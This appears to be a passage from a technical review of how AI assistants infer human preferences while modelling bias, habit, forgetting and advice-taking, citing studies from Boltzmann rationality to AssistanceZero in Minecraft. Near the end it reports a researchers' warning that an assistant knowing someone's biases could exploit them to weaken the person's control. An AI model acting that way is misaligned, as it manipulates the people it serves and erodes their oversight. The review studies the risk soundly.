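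In both studies, the agent performed the same task that people had judged, and the researchers could check its performance against a known score. If the learned reward had been badly wrong, they would have noticed and could have collected more data, as Knox and colleagues did. An assistant that has to infer what someone wants in a new situation has no such score.

Assuming a fixed β can fail even on a narrow task when most preferences share a bias. Horter and colleagues trained language models on multiple-choice questions designed to trigger cognitive biases, using simulated preferences between the correct answer and the biased one. With β fixed at 1 and half the preferences favouring the biased answer, the trained model answered 47.9% of test questions correctly. When three quarters favoured it, the score fell to 1.8%, compared with 42.4% before this training. Other fixed values of β did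 no better. When a second language model estimated how biased each preference was and β varied accordingly, the score was 67.6%. Because the preferences were simulated and the researchers chose the three-to-one ratio, the experiment shows what would happen if annotators were usually wrong in the same way, but doesn't measure how often they are.

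## Assistants built on other models of the human

Horter and colleagues kept the Boltzmann rule but let β vary from one comparison to the next. Others have made similar small fixes, and some have replaced larger parts of the model, which usually requires more human data, more computation or a new assumption about people.

### Repairs that keep the rule

One fix to the Boltzmann model sets a minimum error rate. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a model, used by Paul Christiano and colleagues in 2017, in which annotators follow the Boltzmann rule 90% of the time and otherwise choose uniformly at random. Half of the random choices between two answers are wrong, so these annotators pick the worse answer at least 5% of the time, no matter how much worse it is.

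This limits how much a robot can learn from any one choice, because no choice can multiply the odds by more than 0.95/0.05, or 19. The short-sighted person's walk to the nearer reward, which multiplied the odds for a false hypothesis by about 70 billion, would now multiply them by about 19. But a second walk would multiply them by about 19 again, because the model still treats errors as independent.

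Another repair lets β depend on the situation. A driver may choose well on a dry road and badly on ice. Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, gives every state s its own β(s), so that the probability of a path becomes:

P(ξ) ∝ exp(Σ β(s) × r(s))

The sum runs over the states on the path. In Lerner's version, β(s) and the reward r(s) are both weighted sums of the same features. The formula contains only the product of β(s) and r(s), so swapping the two sets of weights leaves every prediction unchanged. A robot watching one driver therefore can't tell which set describes what the driver cares about and which describes where the driver is careful.

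Lerner proposes watching several people who share a reward but differ in β(s), and treating the weights they have in common as the reward. If they all had the same weak spots, the swap would be possible again. Lerner checked in a small grid world that the method could recover a simulated agent's weights, but did not run the planned experiments on human data.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) keeps β fixed but replaces the true value of each option in the formula with the human's current estimate, which approaches the truth with experience. More exactly, the total error of the estimates grows more slowly than the number of choices. For example, if the total error were 10 after 100 choices and 100 after 10,000, the average error would fall from 0.1 to 0.01. This model suits someone trying unfamiliar teas, but not the smoker, whose mistake doesn't fade with practice.

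### Noise on the whole policy

Laidlaw and Dragan wanted a model that could learn a person's habits. In their example, someone can walk to work by several routes. Route B is the best, but the person takes route A four days in a row. If the robot already knows the person's reward function, the Boltzmann model still predicts route B on the fifth day, because it treats the first four choices as independent mistakes.

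Their *Boltzmann policy distribution* applies the exponential once, to the person's choice of a policy:

P(π) ∝ exp(β × J(π))

J(π) is the total discounted reward that policy π earns on average. People are more likely to have good policies than bad ones, but each person keeps the same policy, so each of their actions is evidence about the next.

To see the effect, suppose that there are only two routes and three possible policies, that B is better than A by 1, and that β = 1. For simplicity, we can score each policy by its average daily reward:

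| Policy | Daily reward | Probability at first | After four days on route A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 1 | 50.6% | 0% |
| Toss a coin each day | 0.5 | 30.7% | 9.3% |
| Always A | 0 | 18.6% | 90.7% |

The robot at first gives route A a probability of 34%, which rises to 95% after four days. The ordinary Boltzmann model gives route A a probability of 27% every day.

The same change would help with the smoker from the first section. With the three policies "always smoke", "never smoke" and "toss a coin", the odds for "prefers smoking" level off at 2.7 to 1 instead of reaching ten trillion to one after thirty days, because thirty cigarettes are evidence of only one habit. But if we scored each policy by its total reward over the thirty days, with the same β, the odds would reach ten trillion to one again.

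Laidlaw and Dragan expected their model to improve reward inference but left that for later work. They tested it on prediction and collaboration when the reward is already known.

The main drawback is the amount of computation required. There are far too many policies to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan approximate the distribution with a neural network that takes in the current state and a vector of random numbers, 1,000 of them in the main experiments. Each vector produces a different policy. Training pushes the network towards policies that score well and towards variety. The variety is too hard to calculate directly, so a second network learns to distinguish these policies from a reference set, while the first learns to produce policies that the second can't distinguish. This kind of training tends to be unstable.

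The reference set also contains an assumption about how consistent people are. Laidlaw and Dragan tried two settings for it and predicted people better with the one in which each person nearly always does the same thing in the same state.

To predict a player's next action during a game, they drew 50,000 policies from the model, simulated a game with each, and trained another network to predict each action from the earlier ones. This requires a simulator and the player's reward function, but no human data.

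They tested the predictions on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks make and deliver soup. On all three kitchen layouts, the ordinary Boltzmann model was no more accurate than guessing. The policy version did nearly as well as an imitation model trained on other people's games, although it learned about each player only from the current game, which lasted about three minutes.

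The comparison with guessing is a little unfair to the Boltzmann model, because players stood still more often than they did anything else. A version of the new model with no information about the reward also seemed to do well, largely by predicting that players would stand still. When Laidlaw and Dragan left out the times players stood still, that version did badly. The Boltzmann model improved but still did worse than the policy version and the imitation model.

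They then trained robot cooks, each to work with one of these human models, and paired them with a simulated person who imitated other recorded players. Robots trained with the policy version consistently did better than those trained with the Boltzmann human, and performed close to those trained with an imitation model.

Surprisingly, robots that could remember their partner's earlier actions did about as well as robots that couldn't, so most of the benefit probably came from practising with a wide variety of partners rather than from learning one partner's habits. Laidlaw and Dragan suggest that robots with memory may be harder to train.

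### People who misunderstand their own actions

The policy distribution can capture that someone always takes the longer route, but not why. The person may like the view or may not know that the shorter route exists, and a helpful robot would act differently in each case.

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, trace people's mistakes to false beliefs about what their actions do. Suppose someone steers a robot with a joystick without noticing that its left and right are swapped. They push left to reach a door on the left, and the robot moves right. A learning algorithm that models the joystick correctly, and models the person as understanding it too, will infer that they want to go right.

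Reddy and colleagues keep the exponential rule but calculate the Q-values from the person's beliefs. In this example, the Q-value of pushing left is the value of moving left, because that is what the person expects to happen. The person's choices are then nearly optimal for the joystick they believe they are using.

The robot first has to learn what the person believes. Reddy and colleagues give the person training tasks with known rewards and look for the beliefs that make the person's actions most probable. One training task isn't enough, because the robot could explain any behavior by supposing that the person expects every action to lead straight to the goal. Several tasks with different goals make this explanation much harder to maintain. Another remedy is to assume that the person expects only results that some real action could produce.

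Once the robot has learned the person's beliefs, it can help without knowing their goal. It works out where the person expected their push to take them, then chooses the action that actually leads there. With the swapped joystick, it would move left whenever the person pushed left.

In a simulated grid world, maximum causal entropy IRL recovered accurate rewards with the learned beliefs, but not under the assumption that the simulated person understood the real effects of their actions. In a study with 12 people playing Lunar Lander, the learned beliefs explained the players' actions better than the game's real physics did, and the researchers used them to help people fly.

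The method requires accurate knowledge of how the world works. It also assumes that the person's beliefs don't change, which is reasonable for someone who has practised with a robot arm and still finds it awkward, but less so for a beginner. In practice, it also needs the training tasks with known rewards, because Reddy and colleagues found that correctly inferring the person's beliefs was usually too difficult without them.

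Some assumption like this is unavoidable, because behaviour alone can't separate a bias from a preference. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (De Peuter and Kaski, 2022) cites a 2019 investigation by Rohin Shah and colleagues of the assumptions under which a robot could learn biases purely from data. Reddy and colleagues' method relies on known rewards, so when someone steers away from a target they are supposed to reach, the robot can rule out the explanation that they didn't want to reach it.

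### People who forget

People also make mistakes because they have limited time to think and imperfect memories. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025), in *More Than Irrational*, cite work by Athul Paul Jacob, Abhishek Gupta and Jacob Andreas that explains suboptimal behaviour by a limited budget for inference, and they add a model of memory. In their example, someone looks for a mislaid phone in several unlikely places. The search seems irrational to anyone who saw where the phone went, but it may make sense given what the person remembers.

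In one model, the person keeps a record of everything they have seen and done, and parts of the record fade. At each step, the person uses Bayes' rule to work out what is probably true from whatever remains, then chooses by the Boltzmann rule. The model retains β and adds a separate parameter, θ, for forgetting. A lost memory can affect many later choices, so the resulting errors aren't independent.

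Zhu and colleagues tested the model in a maze shaped like a T. The simulated person starts in a corridor. A room at the bottom contains an object, such as a ball, and the person earns a reward for reaching the arm of the T that has the same object, with a larger reward for getting there sooner. At every step, each remembered sighting of the object disappears with probability θ. The researchers trained a separate policy for each value of θ, so these people act as if they know how forgetful they are:

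| θ | What the simulated person does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Looks at the object once and goes straight to the correct arm |
| 0.4 | Spends extra steps looking at the object before leaving |
| 0.7 | Sometimes forgets on the way and goes back to check |
| 1 | Picks an arm at random without looking at the object |

Looking for longer helps because only one of the person's sightings has to survive. With θ = 0.4, a sighting that has to last three more steps survives with probability 0.6³, or 22%. If the person had also looked on the two steps before that, those sightings would have to last four and five steps, and the chance that at least one of the three survives would be 37%.

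An assistant that assumed perfect memory would misread this behaviour. When the person with θ = 0.7 turned round and walked back to the bottom room, the assistant would have to treat the walk as a series of mistakes or conclude that the person liked being there.

Zhu and colleagues' assistant instead estimates θ while it observes the person. It considers eleven values from 0 to 1 and, for each, simulates many versions of what the person might remember. For each version, it calculates what the person would believe and how likely they would be to take the action it just observed. Versions that made the action likely gain weight, as do the values of θ that produced them. An exact calculation would have to include every possible memory, and their number grows very rapidly with time.

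The average error in the estimate of θ fell by 90% within 45 steps and by 95% within 78, and was about 0.009 after 100 steps. Neighbouring values were sometimes hard to tell apart. In one run with a true θ of 0.4, the assistant also treated 0.6 as plausible for a while, because the two values lead to similar behaviour.

The researchers then let the assistant either remind the person of something they had seen, for a small penalty, or suggest an action, for a larger one. It learned to leave people alone when θ was 0.3 or less. When θ was between 0.4 and 0.8, it gave more reminders and suggestions, and often gave its reminders just before the person had to choose an arm. When θ was 0.9 or more, it relied more on suggesting actions, since these people were likely to forget a reminder at once.

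All of this depends on the assistant knowing a lot in advance. It had an exact model of the maze and of how memories fade, apart from θ. Its simulated users followed that model, believed every reminder, and accepted a suggested action only when they were unsure what to do. The assistant also knew which arm was correct, so the experiment tests whether it can learn how someone forgets, not what they want.

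### Advice that people can refuse

An assistant that gives advice has to predict whether people will take it. *Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Dieckow and Murena, 2026) shows that suggesting the best action at every step can leave people worse off than no help.

In one example, a user first chooses left or right. Left ends the task with a reward of 0.5. Right leads to a second choice, where left gives −1 and right gives +1. The best plan is to go right twice, for a reward of 1. An inexperienced user acting alone goes left at the first choice and gets 0.5. If this user reached the second choice, they would pick at random and get 0 on average.

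Now an assistant suggests going right both times, and the user accepts each suggestion with probability α. With probability 1 − α, the user ignores the first suggestion and gets 0.5. With probability α, they accept it and reach the second choice, where they accept again with probability α and get 1, or pick at random and get 0 on average. The expected reward is:

(1 − α) × 0.5 + α × α

At α = 0.25 this is 0.375 + 0.0625 = 0.44, less than the user would get alone. The assistant has led the user to a place where they need its advice but usually ignore it. For this user, advice to go right twice helps only if α is above 0.5.

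The repair is to plan for what the user will really do. Dieckow and Murena build a new MDP in which a suggestion has its intended effect with probability α, and otherwise the user does whatever they would have done alone, which is their *fallback* behaviour. They then look for the best suggestions in this new problem:

| Acceptance α | Best actions for the task | Best suggestions for this user |
|---|---|---|
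| 0.1 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

When α is below 0.5, the assistant suggests going left at the start. Dieckow and Murena prove that suggestions chosen this way never leave the user worse off than they would be without the assistant, provided the assistant knows α and the user's fallback behaviour.

Usually it doesn't, so it has to learn them from how the user responds. The probability of an action is:

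P(action) = α × (1 if it matches the suggestion, otherwise 0) + (1 − α) × P(action as fallback)

Suppose the assistant knows that the user's fallback is to go left, and assigns equal probability to α being 0.2 or 0.8. It suggests going right, and the user goes left. The probability of the user going left was 0.8 if α is 0.2, and 0.2 if α is 0.8, so the assistant now assigns a probability of 0.8 to α being 0.2. Before each suggestion, the assistant draws several possible users from its belief, finds the best advice for each, and picks one of these suggestions at random.

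Dieckow and Murena tested this on simulated users who had to reach a target in a grid but felt drawn to some landmarks and repelled by others. When the assistant knew the user, advice planned for that user earned more on average than advice planned for the task, especially when α was low. In a grid designed with strongly repellent zones, an assistant that had to learn about the user did as well as one that already knew them, for α up to 0.3. The most harmful mistake was greatly overestimating α. When users became less willing to accept advice over time, the assistant learned to save its suggestions for the states where they mattered most.

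This approach needs no theory of why people ignore advice, but the assistant must know the task's reward. In the grid, the assistant was rewarded for getting users to the target quickly, and it treated their feelings about landmarks as obstacles to that goal. If someone avoids a landmark for a good reason, those feelings belong in the reward, where an assistance game would include them.

De Peuter and Kaski study the harder case, which they call *zero-shot assistance*, where the assistant knows neither the reward nor the bias and has to learn both during a single task. For example, an architect designing a house for a new client may be unable to describe everything that matters and may not notice their own biases.

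Their simulated users choose an action by the Boltzmann rule, using Q-values that may contain a bias. The assistant then asks, in effect, whether they have considered some other action. They switch to it with probability:

P(switch) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β₂ × (Q of suggestion − Q of own choice)))

The second choice has its own rationality parameter, β₂, because comparing two actions is easier than thinking of a good one. Suppose β₂ = 1, the user's own choice is worth 1, and the suggestion is worth 3. An unbiased user accepts the suggestion 88% of the time. If a bias makes it look worth 0, the user accepts it only 27% of the time. An assistant that didn't account for the bias would take refusals as evidence that the user disliked the suggested action.

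In one experiment, users planned a day trip from 100 sights. About half of them had an *anchoring* bias and would not consider adding any sight more than 500 metres from their current route. After 18 actions, users with the assistant had significantly better trips than users with any of the alternatives, which learned a reward and then made the decisions themselves. De Peuter and Kaski also tried assistants that assumed every user had the bias, or that none did. After 11 actions, both did significantly worse than the assistant that inferred whether each user had the bias.

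In the other experiment, users managed the stock of three products over 50 rounds and were too optimistic or too pessimistic about demand:

| Kind of help | Average reward |
|---|---|
| None | 123.7 |
| Assistant takes most decisions and sometimes hands control back | 163.1 |
| Assistant watches ten decisions, then takes over | 165.6 |
| Advice, with some decisions by the assistant | 175.0 |
| Advice only | 185.5 |
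| Assistant takes every decision and knows the true reward | 187.6 |

Advice alone did almost as well as automation that was given the true reward. In the day-trip experiment, the assistant's reward estimates were only slightly better than those of the methods it was compared with, so De Peuter and Kaski attribute more of its success to the user's ability to ignore bad advice, whereas an automated system's bad decisions take effect.

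That protection works only if people recognize bad advice, as the simulated users generally did. The assistant also had the correct form of the user model, including the Boltzmann rule and the type of bias, and the experiments did not test what happens when that form is wrong. De Peuter and Kaski also warn that an assistant with an accurate model of someone's biases could exploit those biases to weaken the person's control.

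### Building houses in Minecraft

Most of these studies used small problems and simulated users. Laidlaw and colleagues built a much larger assistance game in a version of Minecraft, a video game in which players build with blocks, and tested their assistant with real people. Only the human sees the plan of the house. The pair gains 1 point for each correct change to the blocks and loses 1 for each wrong change. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, whereas earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals.

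The AssistanceZero algorithm trains a neural network to predict both the finished house and the human's next action. The assistant uses these predictions to search through sequences of actions, much as a chess program does. It learns by playing many games with a simulated human, so its training depends on the human model.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight human models of three kinds. Two were *reward-based* and learned to build the house efficiently. One of these approximated the Boltzmann human. Three were *imitation* models, which learned from 18 recorded games played by five people. The other three were mixed. They used an imitation model to propose likely actions, then planned ahead to find those that would earn more reward. This table compares the two reward-based models with the best predictor of each other kind. The log loss is for predictions of what people did when they played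 alone:

| Human model | Log loss | House completed after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-based, approximately Boltzmann | 12.23 | 99% |
| Reward-based, aiming for the best action | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 41% |
| Mixed | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

If the log losses use natural logarithms, the approximately Boltzmann model did worse than guessing evenly among the roughly 20,000 possible actions, which would give a loss of about 9.9. It must have assigned high probabilities to actions people didn't take. It also built much faster than people. These results are strong evidence against that particular model, but a noisier Boltzmann model might have done better.

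The imitation model predicted individual actions best but built too slowly, because its small errors accumulated. The mixed model predicted almost as well and built at nearly the speed of a real person. An imitation model with a memory of earlier actions predicted better than one without, which fits Laidlaw and Dragan's argument about habits.

The researchers then trained an assistant with each human model and tested each assistant with all eight. The mixed models produced the best assistants overall, and the reward-based models produced the worst. But the tests used simulated humans, most of which were imitation or mixed models, and this may have favoured assistants trained on similar models.

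Only one of these assistants, the AssistanceZero assistant trained with the mixed model in the table, was tested with real people. Sixteen participants each built a house under four conditions: alone, with this assistant, with an expert human helper, and with an AI assistant trained to imitate such a helper. They needed significantly fewer building actions with the AssistanceZero assistant than alone. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, they rated it 3.1 on average, the expert 4.0, and the imitator 1.7. They were impressed that it learned from corrections. For example, after someone removed one or two wrong blocks, it would remove others like them.

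The study shows that an assistance game can produce a useful assistant for real people. It can't show how much of the benefit came from the mixed human model, because no participant tried an assistant trained with a Boltzmann human. The planning algorithm mattered. When the same imitation model simulated the human, AssistanceZero built 27% of the house, while a standard reinforcement-learning method built at most 7%.

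Laidlaw and colleagues suggest using the same approach to train chatbots. One language model, perhaps trained further on real conversations, would play a person with a task, and another would judge whether the chatbot had helped to finish it. How well the first model imitated people would limit how well the chatbot learned to help them.
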